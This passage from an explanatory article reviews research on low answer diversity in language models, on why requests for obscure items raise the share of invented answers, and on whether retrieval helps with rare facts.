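| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced nearly all the gain for jokes, while asking for probabilities produced most of it for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit on simple questions with many right answers. Given room for 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the valid ones when the prompt asked for all of them, and 77.6% with the original prompt from *Verbalized Sampling*. Asking for probabilities seems worthwhile for creative work, but a plain request for many items may work as well or better for a list of facts.

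More variety also doesn't necessarily mean rarer answers. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with a probability for each, its figures closely matched how often each state appears in a large training corpus. That is much more varied than repeating California and Texas, but California still comes up far more often than Wyoming. Someone who wants rare options needs the version of the prompt that asks for low-probability answers. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, lowering the probability limit in the prompt made creative writing more varied.

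### Measuring variety across repeated answers

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models 1,100 prompts and collected ten answers to each. They wrote 100 of the prompts, such as "Tell me a riddle" and "List a capital city in Africa", and took the other 1,000 from real ChatGPT conversations. They counted two answers as distinct if someone who had read one would probably benefit from reading the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names is a repeat.

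A small model trained on 1,000 human judgments classified answers as distinct or not. Its classifications matched human judgments on 79% of test pairs according to the paper's main text, but 71% according to its appendix, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

The benchmark also has a utility score, based on a hypothetical user who reads the answers in order and, after each one, has an 80% chance of wanting another. Later answers therefore count less. New answers score from 1 to 10 for quality, and repeats score zero. A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score about 2.2.

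| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored barely more than a model that repeated one perfect answer. Smaller models usually gave more distinct answers than larger ones from the same family. But the smallest Llama model, which gave the most distinct answers, had one of the lower utility scores, so many of its answers must have been poor.

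Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 prompts they had written. They named eight different cars when asked for the best car to get in 2023, while all five GPT-4o responses printed in the paper gave the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. When asked for a winner of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, the eight people gave seven different names, while GPT-4o gave Maryam Mirzakhani four times out of five.

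The comparison sets one model answering repeatedly against eight people answering once each. One person asked repeatedly about cars would probably give the same answer too. But millions of people consult the same chatbot, so its usual answer reaches far more car buyers than any one person's.

The researchers then tried to get more variety from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Telling the models to give each user a novel answer barely helped, probably because a model has no access to its answers to other users and so has nothing specific to avoid. Keeping the earlier answers in the conversation and asking for a different one each time made all three roughly as varied as the eight people. Users can give a model specific answers to avoid by listing the options they already know. Listing several will probably work better than excluding just one, given how readily GPT-4o replaced 42 with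 37.

### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its critics

Different models also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests, had each model respond to each request 50 times, and reported results for 25 models in detail.

Researchers compared the embeddings of models' responses on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

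The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the responses from 25 models formed a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the request for a metaphor about time with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 50 times each. Another model then identified what each of the 750 responses compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of responses, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. These add up to more than 100% because some responses offered several metaphors. The researchers conclude that the responses have one dominant image and a long tail of others, rather than two clusters.

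This correction offers little help to somebody who wants an unusual metaphor. Most of the rarer metaphors came from five models that tended to list several options. Among the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river, and 26 of the 37 images in the full set never appeared. The river's share was 90.2% in responses from 43 of the original study's models. The lists do show that the models can produce other images without special prompting, which fits the evidence that asking for several answers helps.

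Time was also an unusually favorable example, because Schaeffer and colleagues tested 12 topics, including love, food and the internet, and responses from a single model were most similar when the topic was time.

Schaeffer and colleagues' stronger criticism is that Jiang and colleagues used too low a baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared responses to the same request with responses to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of only about 0.1. But any two sensible metaphors about time share a subject and a style. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8.

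Much of the reported similarity therefore comes from the responses answering the same request. That doesn't explain all of it, because the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs. *Artificial Hivemind* now describes the unrelated responses as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

The two groups also disagreed about remedies. Jiang and colleagues had tried min-p sampling, a way of choosing tokens that is meant to increase variety, and 61.2% of pairs still exceeded 0.8. In a passage that Schaeffer and colleagues quote, they concluded that developers needed to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the failure of one sampling method doesn't rule out cheaper fixes, and tested five rewordings of "Write a metaphor about" a topic:

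- asking for a "creative" metaphor
- asking for an original, memorable metaphor that avoids clichés
- asking for inspiration from an unexpected domain, with "bonus points" for creativity
- telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery
- telling it to consider what most language models would write, then choose a different approach

One measure of variety was effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings spread out. All five rewordings raised it on average. The poet prompt raised it most, from 17.4 to 28.9 within a single model and from 43.7 to 120.2 across all 15 models combined.

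These gains are probably smaller than they sound. The researchers also had a model label the main idea in each response. With the strongest prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% of the responses that could be labeled to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas (the number of equally common ideas that would give the same spread) rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. The labels are also less reliable for the reworded prompts, because the share of responses with no clear main idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%.

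The prompts therefore made the most common idea less dominant but did not clearly add new ones. *NoveltyBench* also found that instructing models to be novel made little difference to the number of distinct answers. The effect of such instructions on the accuracy of factual answers is a separate question.

### A comparison with human answers

Time as a river is an ancient metaphor, so a model that uses it constantly might just be imitating people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses for comparison but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

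*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares model answers with human answers from OpenAssistant, a collection of chats written by volunteers. The researchers chose 390 prompts in 13 languages, most with at least three human answers, and had 23 open-weight models answer each prompt 50 times. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between those from different models and 0.657 between those from different people.

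The fairest comparison, between different models and different people, gives a gap of 0.093. Different models' answers were more alike than different people's in 12 of the 13 languages, all except Basque. Answers from a single model were more alike than human answers in every language. Switching to another model therefore adds some variety, but not as much as asking another person.

The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could distort the measured gap between a single model and people. But that gap barely changed when the researchers cut every response to 500 characters. It also appeared with two other embedding models and with a measure based only on shared strings of letters.

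Models that translated better into a language also tended to give less varied answers in it. In some cases, a weak model's answers varied only because it was failing. For example, the smallest Gemma model looked very diverse in Japanese and Basque because its text was incoherent.

This is good evidence that mode collapse goes beyond imitating what people usually write. The number of ideas the models miss is harder to estimate, because a difference in embedding similarity doesn't translate directly into a number of ideas. The prompts were also general requests to an assistant that didn't ask for anything unusual.

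### Common choices in code and information

The tendency to give common answers also affects practical decisions, such as which software libraries to use. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Zhang et al., 2026) examined code from eight models. In up to 45% of cases, the models' use of popular libraries such as NumPy, which handles numerical calculations in Python, was unnecessary and differed from the reference solution.

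When new projects needed high performance and Python was a poor choice, the models still chose it 58% of the time. They never chose Rust, a language designed for fast programs. The advantages of a popular language, such as better documentation and more people who can maintain the code, don't make up for failing to meet the project's main requirement. Users who don't know the alternatives are unlikely to ask for them.

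The information in models' answers is also narrower than what a web search finds. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, compared 27 systems with Google search on 155 topics. They gave each system 200 prompts per topic, such as a request for an essay, and split the responses into 70 million claims. They then grouped claims with the same meaning and calculated:

diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

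Here pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. The result is the number of equally common claims that would be as diverse as the actual set. A system that makes 1,000 different claims equally often scores 1,000. The score is much lower if a few of those claims dominate.

The top 40 search results had an average diversity score of 3,110 per topic. GPT-5, the most diverse of the 27 systems, averaged 2,621, about 16% less. The true gap is probably larger, because the sampling method favored the models. The gap has been closing, with diversity rising over time in every model family except Qwen, and rising most in GPT-5 and Gemma 3. Giving a model search results also increased its diversity substantially.

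As in *NoveltyBench*, larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models memorize more, which makes their answers to similar prompts more alike. The diversity measure may also contribute because it doesn't check whether claims are true, so some of the smaller models' advantage could be hallucination. For example, a small model that invents ten different birthplaces for a politician scores higher than a large one that gives the right birthplace every time.

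The study covered well-documented topics, so its results provide little evidence about obscure ones. For five of eight countries, the models' claims about local topics reflected English Wikipedia significantly more than Wikipedia in the local language. When asked in English about a French or Russian subject, a model may therefore omit facts that are common knowledge in that country.

### When the right answer is an unlikely one

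Models' tendency to produce probable text can also cause mistakes in tasks where a rule determines the right answer. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicted this from the way models learn to guess the next word. For example, models reversed a list of words more accurately when the reversed list was a likely sequence than when it was unlikely. Reversing a list requires no rare facts, so gaps in the model's knowledge can't explain the difference.

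In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their earlier tests on OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason before answering. In one test, o1 had to decode messages in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 92% of messages correctly when the answer was a very likely piece of text, but only 47% when it was a very unlikely one.

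On rare versions of common tasks, o1 did much better than older models. It was almost perfect at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and also from the second letters, which people rarely use. When some tasks were made harder, o1 again did worse on the rare versions. For example, when all the words in a list began with "i", it was worse at sorting them into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order. It also often wrote more reasoning for unlikely answers, even when it got them right.

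Reasoning has since removed most errors on simple tasks of this kind. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with reasoning set to high. On one item, GPT-5.4 went from 0 to 100 correct answers out of 100. The two Claude models were always right either way. Letter counting is another task where a model can give a plausible guess instead of doing a simple calculation, though it doesn't directly test unlikely answers.

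Famous puzzles provide a more direct test, because a small change can make the well-known answer wrong. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 riddles. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the answer is that Monday is three days after Friday.

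Nine models got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones right. In about 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles, they answered as if there were a trick when there wasn't. People usually answered the altered riddles correctly even though they read the same question, "How is this possible?", which suggests a trick.

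Memorization seems to be part of the problem. The researchers gave each model the beginning of the original riddles and checked whether it could continue them word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models without extended reasoning, so their results show how the models perform by default, not the best they can do. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the smallest drop, got 91% of all the riddles right. *Phantom Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern with 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The best of the 11 models it tested were nearly perfect on the originals and much worse on the variants. Prompts that encouraged careful thinking helped but didn't close the gap.

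Reasoning also seems to help with probability puzzles. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that performance dropped by an average of more than 20% when researchers disguised famous paradoxes, and the models that didn't reason first did worst. One puzzle was a version of the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant decides whether to switch doors. Several models still recommended switching, which is right in the classic version but wrong in the altered one.

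Current models are therefore much less prone to these errors when they reason, but they can still give the usual answer to a familiar puzzle when they reply immediately. Reasoning may help less with a bakery slogan or a book recommendation, because a model can check that the cowboy's dates add up but can't calculate whether many other people have received the same slogan.

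## What an instruction to be unusual does to accuracy

Asking for something lesser-known raises the share of invented answers even if it doesn't change what the model knows. The request rules out famous answers, which are almost always real, and leaves the obscure and invented ones. Experiments suggest that asking for originality can also lower the quality of what a model writes, but researchers don't yet know how much extra error a word like "obscure" causes.

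### How excluding famous answers concentrates the errors

Suppose many people ask a model to recommend a book on beekeeping, and it names a famous real book 90% of the time, an obscure real one 6% of the time and an invented one 4% of the time. These numbers are illustrative.

Now suppose they ask for a lesser-known book, and the model leaves out the famous ones. If the other answers keep their proportions, with 4 invented books for every 6 real ones, the invented share rises to 4/(4 + 6), or 40%. The share rises even though the model is the same, because the request excludes most of its correct answers.

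In general, if F, R and I are the shares of famous, obscure real and invented answers:

invented share after exclusion = I/(R + I) = I/(1 − F)

Excluding famous answers multiplies the error rate by 1/(1 − F), where F is the share of answers that are famous. The error rate doubles if half the answers are famous and rises tenfold if 90% are. Mode collapse raises F, so a chatbot that rarely makes mistakes on ordinary requests can still be unreliable on unusual ones.

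Models don't always follow the instruction fully. If the word "lesser-known" removed only half of the famous answers, 4 of the remaining 55 answers, or about 7%, would be invented. That lower share wouldn't help someone who wants a rare book, because they would discard the remaining famous titles anyway, and 40% of the rest would still be invented. People who skip the titles they recognize also filter out famous books, even without a special prompt. An expert who also knows half of the obscure real books is worse off, because 4 of the 7 titles new to them, or 57%, don't exist.

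A filter that removes famous books never removes an invented one, because nobody has heard of it. Invented items can also affect research on popularity bias. *EchoTrace* (2026) examined a recommendation system in which a language model names the items itself. The system's bias toward popular items stayed the same or fell slightly, but 4% to 13% of its recommendations were hallucinations. *EchoTrace* suggests that these hallucinations may have made the recommendations look more diverse than they were.

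The 40% figure holds only if the ratio of obscure real books to invented ones stays at six to four. Adding "lesser-known" to the prompt might instead lead the model to draw on articles about overlooked books and name more real ones, or it might lead the model to invent more titles. Abstention would also change the result. If the model left out half of the titles it would otherwise invent, the invented share would fall to 2/(2 + 6), or 25%.

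### Why people may miss the inventions

Someone who asks for an obscure book expects not to recognize the title and may not be surprised if a quick search finds little, whereas an unfamiliar title would probably make them suspicious if they had asked for a famous book. An invented answer can also contain real details, as in Niimi's example of a nonexistent article attributed to a real journal.

Many invented references get past the people who use them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) conservatively estimates that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025. They disproportionately credited already prominent scholars. A well-known name probably makes an unfamiliar title more believable, so checking that the author exists is not enough to verify a reference.

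A persuasive description could make errors even harder to detect. *HELM* (2026), which evaluates recommendation systems built on language models, found a gap between experts' ratings of the systems' explanations and the accuracy of those explanations. The researchers warn that users may accept compelling but inaccurate explanations, and recommend training models to express appropriate confidence about niche items.

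None of this directly compares how often people notice invented obscure items with how often they notice invented famous ones. A difference seems likely, but its size is unknown.

### What happens when a list outlasts the model's knowledge

A model has learned only a limited number of items that fit a request. If it has learned K suitable items and lists n, where n is larger than K, at least n − K entries must be repeats, unsuitable or invented. Suppose a model has learned the titles of 24 famous beekeeping books and six obscure ones. It could fill an ordinary list of 20 without a mistake, but a list of 20 lesser-known books would have at least 14 bad entries.

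*Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this kind of padding. The researchers gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 academic papers and asked for the authors. Among GPT-4o's answers with at least one correct author, 34.2% of the names listed first were wrong, compared with 75.5% of those listed tenth.

Short author lists explain part of that increase. The papers had 3.7 authors on average, so a tenth name was often wrong because the paper had no tenth author. But GPT-4o also recalled later authors less well. It left out the first author in 41.7% of cases and the tenth, where there was one, in 70.5%.

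The models listed too many names for papers with few authors. They gave an average of 2.5 names for single-author papers, of which 2.3 were wrong, and 10 names for papers with 11 or more authors, of which seven were wrong. The wrong names may belong to real people, so they may not all be made up.

The prompt required a list of names and gave no option to decline, so a chatbot that can stop may do better. But a user who writes "name ten" creates similar pressure. Writing "Name up to ten, and stop if you run out of ones you are sure of" at least makes a short list acceptable.

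Models sometimes return short or repetitive lists rather than padding them with invented items. In *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026), researchers gave ChatGPT lists of items that users had chosen before and asked for 50 recommendations for each user. With the simplest prompt, about 71% of the lists had fewer than 50 items or contained repeats. This is inconvenient but much safer than inventing items, because the user can see the problem.

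### Asking for originality in stories, poems and practical problems

An instruction to be unusual excludes famous answers, which would raise the error rate even if it had no other effect. Researchers can test whether it reduces accuracy further by comparing the same model's output with and without the instruction.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a small model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, on 250 prompts for each of three tasks: finishing a short story, writing a line of poetry, and solving a practical problem with everyday objects. One version of the prompt explicitly asked for rare, high-quality output and had the model reason first.

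They measured originality as the share of short word sequences that don't appear in the training text. GPT-4o rated quality, using criteria that depended on the task. For the practical problems, it judged whether the solution used the objects in a valid way and would work. Novelty was the harmonic mean of the two scores:

novelty = 2 × originality × quality/(originality + quality)

This average is low if either score is low, so original nonsense gets a low average. The table gives both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, with originality based on sequences of six words.

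| Task | Quality, ordinary prompt | Quality, novelty prompt | Originality, ordinary prompt | Originality, novelty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Poetry | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Practical problems | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Quality fell on all three tasks when the prompt asked for unusual output. Overall novelty still rose slightly for stories and poetry because the text was more original. It fell significantly for practical problems, where the request made the solutions worse but no more original, probably because some of the output was degenerate.

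Over three rounds, the researchers also identified the main ideas in each answer and forbade the model to use them again. Quality again fell on all three tasks, to 0.74 for stories, 0.59 for poetry and 0.56 for practical problems. Listing the answers to avoid may therefore increase variety with some loss of quality.

Recommending an obscure book is more like solving a practical problem than writing a poem, because the answer has to be factually correct. That is a reason to expect some loss of accuracy, but the experiment didn't test facts. OLMo is also small and old by current standards, and GPT-4o's quality ratings correlated only moderately with people's (0.53 to 0.62).

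In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) report a similar drawback in a much newer model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters. They asked it for alternative uses for everyday objects, such as a tin can, and measured originality as the distance between the embeddings of its ideas and those of common uses. Another model rated how useful the ideas were.

| Prompt | Originality | Usefulness |
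|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 10.8 | 4.30 |
| The same, with random personas | 11.9 | 4.28 |
| The same, with unusually varied personas | 13.6 | 4.08 |
| Prompt designed for creativity | about 17.2 | about 3.4 |

Adding a random persona (a short description of a person) to the prompt made the ideas somewhat more original and almost no less useful. The creativity prompt increased originality far more, but it reduced usefulness much more for each point of originality gained. Asking for a modest departure from the usual answers may therefore be a better tradeoff than asking for the most original idea possible.

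Part of the loss in usefulness comes from the instruction itself. Many common uses for a tin can are common because they work well, so excluding them lowers the average usefulness of what remains. People who avoided the obvious uses would probably also give less useful answers.

Asking for creativity doesn't always worsen a model's performance on tasks with correct answers. *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (2025) found that most models scored higher on creativity in such tasks when the prompt explicitly asked for creative content. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason, was an exception. The researchers suggest that the instruction may have drawn it away from the most effective or accurate solutions. On open-ended tasks, every model's creativity score rose.

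Another way to get less typical text is to raise the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. Padmakumar and colleagues found that raising the temperature of the base version of OLMo increased overall novelty at first, but beyond a certain point the loss of quality outweighed the gain in originality. Temperature may affect factual errors differently, since Fan and colleagues found that it made little difference to hallucinations in *HALLUHARD*.

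### Whether creativity and hallucination have a common cause

Asking for something unusual could make a model less accurate, even when the correct answer stays the same, if the same internal processes produce both creative writing and factual errors. An early study, *Shakespearean Sparks* (2025), reported a broadly consistent trade-off between creativity and hallucination across the layers of several models.

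In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) tested the link by changing the internal activity of two open models, Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion).

The first experiment replaced the output of one small component at a time with that component's average output, so that the component no longer responded to the particular text. It measured how much each replacement reduced creativity on two story-writing tests, and picked the ten components in each model with the largest overall effect. It then made the same replacements while the models answered short factual questions.

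Several of these replacements improved factual accuracy more than almost all of 200 replacements of randomly chosen components did. For example, when asked which planet has the solar system's largest volcano, Llama answered Venus, but with one component disabled it correctly answered Mars. The models' text remained about as fluent as before.

Only some of the ten components had this effect, however, and the improvement may not always reflect better knowledge. The test required an exact match with a reference answer. Asked when a film came out in Canada, Llama at first described the film, and gave the date only after the change. Some of the gain could therefore come from more direct answers.

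The second experiment used steering, adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it writes. To find a pattern for creativity, the researchers gave each model 50 sets of three words, such as "petrol, diesel, pump". They asked for a story that used the words in an unconventional way and avoided the obvious storyline, then for a straightforward story with the same words. The pattern, a "creativity direction", was the average difference in internal activity between the two kinds of story.

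Adding this pattern made the models' stories more surprising on the whole but their factual answers less accurate. Subtracting it had the opposite effects. Accuracy fell from 54.2% to 44.0% in one model and from 50.0% to 33.8% in the other between the strongest steering away from creativity and the strongest steering toward it.

In the second model, though, moderately strong steering toward creativity cut accuracy from 45.0% to 38.3% without making the stories more surprising than unsteered ones. That looks more like general damage to the model than a trade-off between accuracy and creativity.

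The researchers also built a "hallucination direction" from the difference in activity between wrong and right answers to 500 trivia questions. The two directions overlapped strongly, with a cosine similarity (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical) of 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama.

A control comparison measured the similarity between the creativity direction and a direction for positive or negative sentiment in film reviews. It was −0.07 in Llama but −0.46 in Qwen. Both values are negative, which supports the idea that creativity and hallucination are related in a specific way. But −0.46 is far from zero, so directions for apparently unrelated qualities can still be substantially linked in Qwen.

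These experiments give better evidence of a causal link than observing that creative models make more mistakes. But they cover only two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, mostly story writing, and factual questions with very short answers. Steering also changes a model's activity directly, and nobody has shown that the phrase "lesser-known" changes it in the same way. It might, because the experiments' creative prompts told the models to avoid the obvious, which is similar to asking for rare options.

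Some methods of reducing hallucinations may not make a model less creative, even if hallucination and creativity share a mechanism. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya et al., 2025) tested three methods of reducing hallucinations on models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. It measured how varied the models' stories were and how often their programs used techniques that didn't appear in human solutions.

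- Chain of Verification has a model draft an answer, write questions to check it, answer them and revise the draft. It generally increased variety, by about 2–8% in stories and up to 12.5% in the smallest model's programs.
- DoLa favors tokens that become more likely in the later layers of the model than in the earlier ones. It usually reduced variety by a few percent, with a maximum drop of about 8% in the smallest model's stories.
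- Giving the model relevant documents made little difference. The researchers tested this only on programs, and suggest that the documents may not have been very relevant.

None of the methods had much effect on whether the programs were correct and obeyed the constraints. Strengthening some layers and weakening others also raised variety without making the programs less correct. This suggests that models can become more original without getting worse at everything else, though results for code may not apply to factual accuracy.

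The study measured creativity but not hallucination, so it doesn't show that Chain of Verification improved both in these models. It does suggest that a model can check a draft without returning to the usual answers. For someone who wants rare options, that makes checking more promising than telling the model to be less creative.

### Getting a model to produce statements that are rare and true

*In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) comes closest to isolating the effect of asking for rare terms. The researchers gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 sentences with blanks, such as one about a person allergic to A who can't eat dish B, which contains ingredient Z. They asked for 200 sets of terms for each of 200 such templates, then repeated the request with one added sentence telling the model to use less frequent terms.

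To see whether the added sentence worked, they used an older model to calculate the log-probability of each completed statement. They then subtracted the average for statements written with the added sentence from the average for those written without it. A positive result would mean that the added sentence had produced rarer statements.

The average was −0.14 for ChatGPT and −0.02 for GPT-4, so the instruction didn't make the statements rarer. Ten wordings, including "Use entities of A and B and Z that are less common", had similar effects. Both models are very old, and current ones may follow the instruction better. The measure depends on the probability of the whole statement, so it could miss a change to one rare word.

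The researchers then built a method that fills one blank at a time. One model generates up to 200 possible terms, a second model checks each one, and the method normally keeps the least probable 75%. The resulting statements were clearly rarer, with an average difference of 0.48. People judged 88.7% of them correct, compared with 84.8% of the statements GPT-4 wrote when simply told to use rarer terms.

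The researchers also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The table shows the percentage of statements that were factually correct on a small sample of templates, with either InstructGPT (an older OpenAI model) or GPT-4 suggesting the terms.

| How the method chose terms | InstructGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| At random, without checking | 73.9 | 83.5 |
| Least probable, without checking | 52.1 | 58.2 |
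| Least probable, with checking | 97.5 | 96.2 |

This is a real example of the effect in the beekeeping calculation. The models themselves did not change, but choosing their less probable suggestions raised the error rate from 26% to 48% for InstructGPT and from about 17% to 42% for GPT-4. Selection may not explain the whole increase, because a rare term in one blank can make the next blank harder to fill. For example, it is harder to name a dish that contains an obscure ingredient than one that contains butter.

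Checking removed most of the errors. The checker's task was easier than suggesting terms, because it only had to classify a complete statement as true or false. Similarly, Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-4o almost never produced the right authors for papers with two or fewer citations, but could often pick the correct list from four options. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice task was 79% after a correction for guessing. Accuracy fell when the wrong lists included real collaborators of the first author, but stayed well above chance.

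This suggests asking for many suggestions, checking each one separately and keeping only those that pass. But the checker in *In Search of the Long-Tail* often rejected true statements, so the final list will be shorter than it could be. GPT-4's average accuracy at judging statements was also about 2 to 4 percentage points lower for rare statements than for common ones, depending on the subject. And choosing the right author list from four is easier than deciding whether a single book exists.

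### The experiment that is still needed

A literature search found no controlled test that changed only a word such as "obscure" in the prompt and compared the accuracy of the answers, though one may exist. The study above that added a sentence asking for rarer terms measured how rare the statements became. However, its accuracy figures for ChatGPT and GPT-4 cover only statements written with that sentence, so they don't show whether the sentence changed accuracy.

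A language model would probably invent more libraries when asked to "Name an obscure Scala library" than when asked to "Name a Scala library", if only because the word "obscure" excludes famous libraries. Comparing the two error rates therefore wouldn't show whether the word has any other effect. To find out, researchers could ask for a Scala library many times, discard the famous ones and calculate what share of the remaining answers are invented. If exclusion is the only effect, the error rate when asking for an obscure library should match that share.

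If the prediction is 40% and the second prompt gives 55%, the word "obscure" reduces accuracy further. If the second prompt gives 25%, the word helps the model either recall real but little-known libraries or abstain when it knows none. The researchers would need to count abstentions separately to know which. They should also try a neutral word, such as "good", because any change to a prompt can affect the answers.

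To distinguish an error rate of 40% from one of 45% by the usual statistical standards, the test would need about 1,500 obscure or invented answers from each prompt. If 90% of the answers to the plain prompt are famous, the test would need about 15,000 answers to that prompt. Software packages would be a good subject, because a program can look up each name in an official registry.

A second version could avoid the problem of exclusion by using questions with one right answer. Researchers could ask "Who wrote this novel?" and "Who wrote this obscure novel?" about the same little-known book. The correct answer is the same, so any increase in wrong answers would have to come from the word "obscure".

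## Searching for the rare answer instead of recalling it

A model can answer a question about something it never learned if it has a suitable document to read. Retrieval supplies one: software fetches documents when the user asks a question and adds them to the prompt. The process has four steps, and rarity makes each of them harder:

- The system writes a search query. A request for "a little-known Scala library that reads spreadsheets" lacks the most useful search term, which is the library's name.
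- A search engine ranks the documents in its collection and returns the top few. If only one page describes the library, everything depends on where that page ranks.
- The model reads those documents. A famous subject has plenty of other pages if one is unclear or won't open, but an obscure one may not.
- The model writes an answer from what it has read and what it remembers. If the documents don't contain the answer, it may guess.

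### When searching helps and when it hurts

PopQA was an early test of whether retrieval helps with rare facts. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built its roughly 14,000 questions from Wikidata. The questions are of 16 kinds, such as where a person was born or who directed a film. They measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views.

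GPT-3, the largest model tested, answered about 35% of all the questions correctly from memory but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. Model size made little difference on those 4,000 questions, where GPT-Neo models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%.

The researchers then used a search system to add one Wikipedia paragraph to each question. With the paragraph, a GPT-Neo model with only 2.7 billion parameters beat unaided GPT-3 on the 4,000 least popular questions. But on popular subjects, GPT-3 did as well or better without it.

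With a search system called Contriever, the paragraph corrected GPT-3's answer to 17% of the questions and spoiled its answer to 10%, for a net gain of 7 points. Mallen and colleagues also reported how often the paragraph contained the right answer in each case. Combining their figures gives these approximate results:

| | Share of questions | GPT-3 alone | GPT-3 with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
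| Paragraph contains the answer | 42% | 51% right | 84% right |
| Paragraph lacks the answer | 58% | 22% right | 10% right |

An unhelpful paragraph cut GPT-3's accuracy by about half. This explains the harm on popular subjects, where GPT-3 could already answer more questions correctly, so there were more correct answers to lose.

Mallen and colleagues proposed searching only when the subject's page views fall below a threshold. They set a separate threshold for each kind of fact, choosing the one that gave the highest accuracy on practice questions. The best version, which combined Contriever retrieval with background passages generated by GPT-3, reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points more than any method without a threshold. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less from the rule, because they had memorized so little that searching was nearly always better.

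The thresholds are long out of date because current models have stored far more facts and can read many documents instead of one paragraph. The reasoning behind the rule still holds, since a search is worth making when the system is more likely to find the answer than the model is to recall it. But page views are a poor guide to which of two obscure subjects is more obscure, and a request for five lesser-known libraries doesn't name a subject whose page views the software could check.

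### Search engines miss rare things too

Contriever is a dense retriever. It uses a neural network to turn the query and every passage into embeddings, then returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. This lets it match "doctor" with "physician". BM25, an older method, matches the words themselves and gives more weight to words that appear in few passages.

A rare name is an advantage in word matching because BM25 gives more weight to words that appear in fewer passages. A word's weight is roughly ln(N/n), where N is the number of passages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, a name that appears in three passages gets a weight of about 15.8, while a word that appears in a million gets about 3.0.

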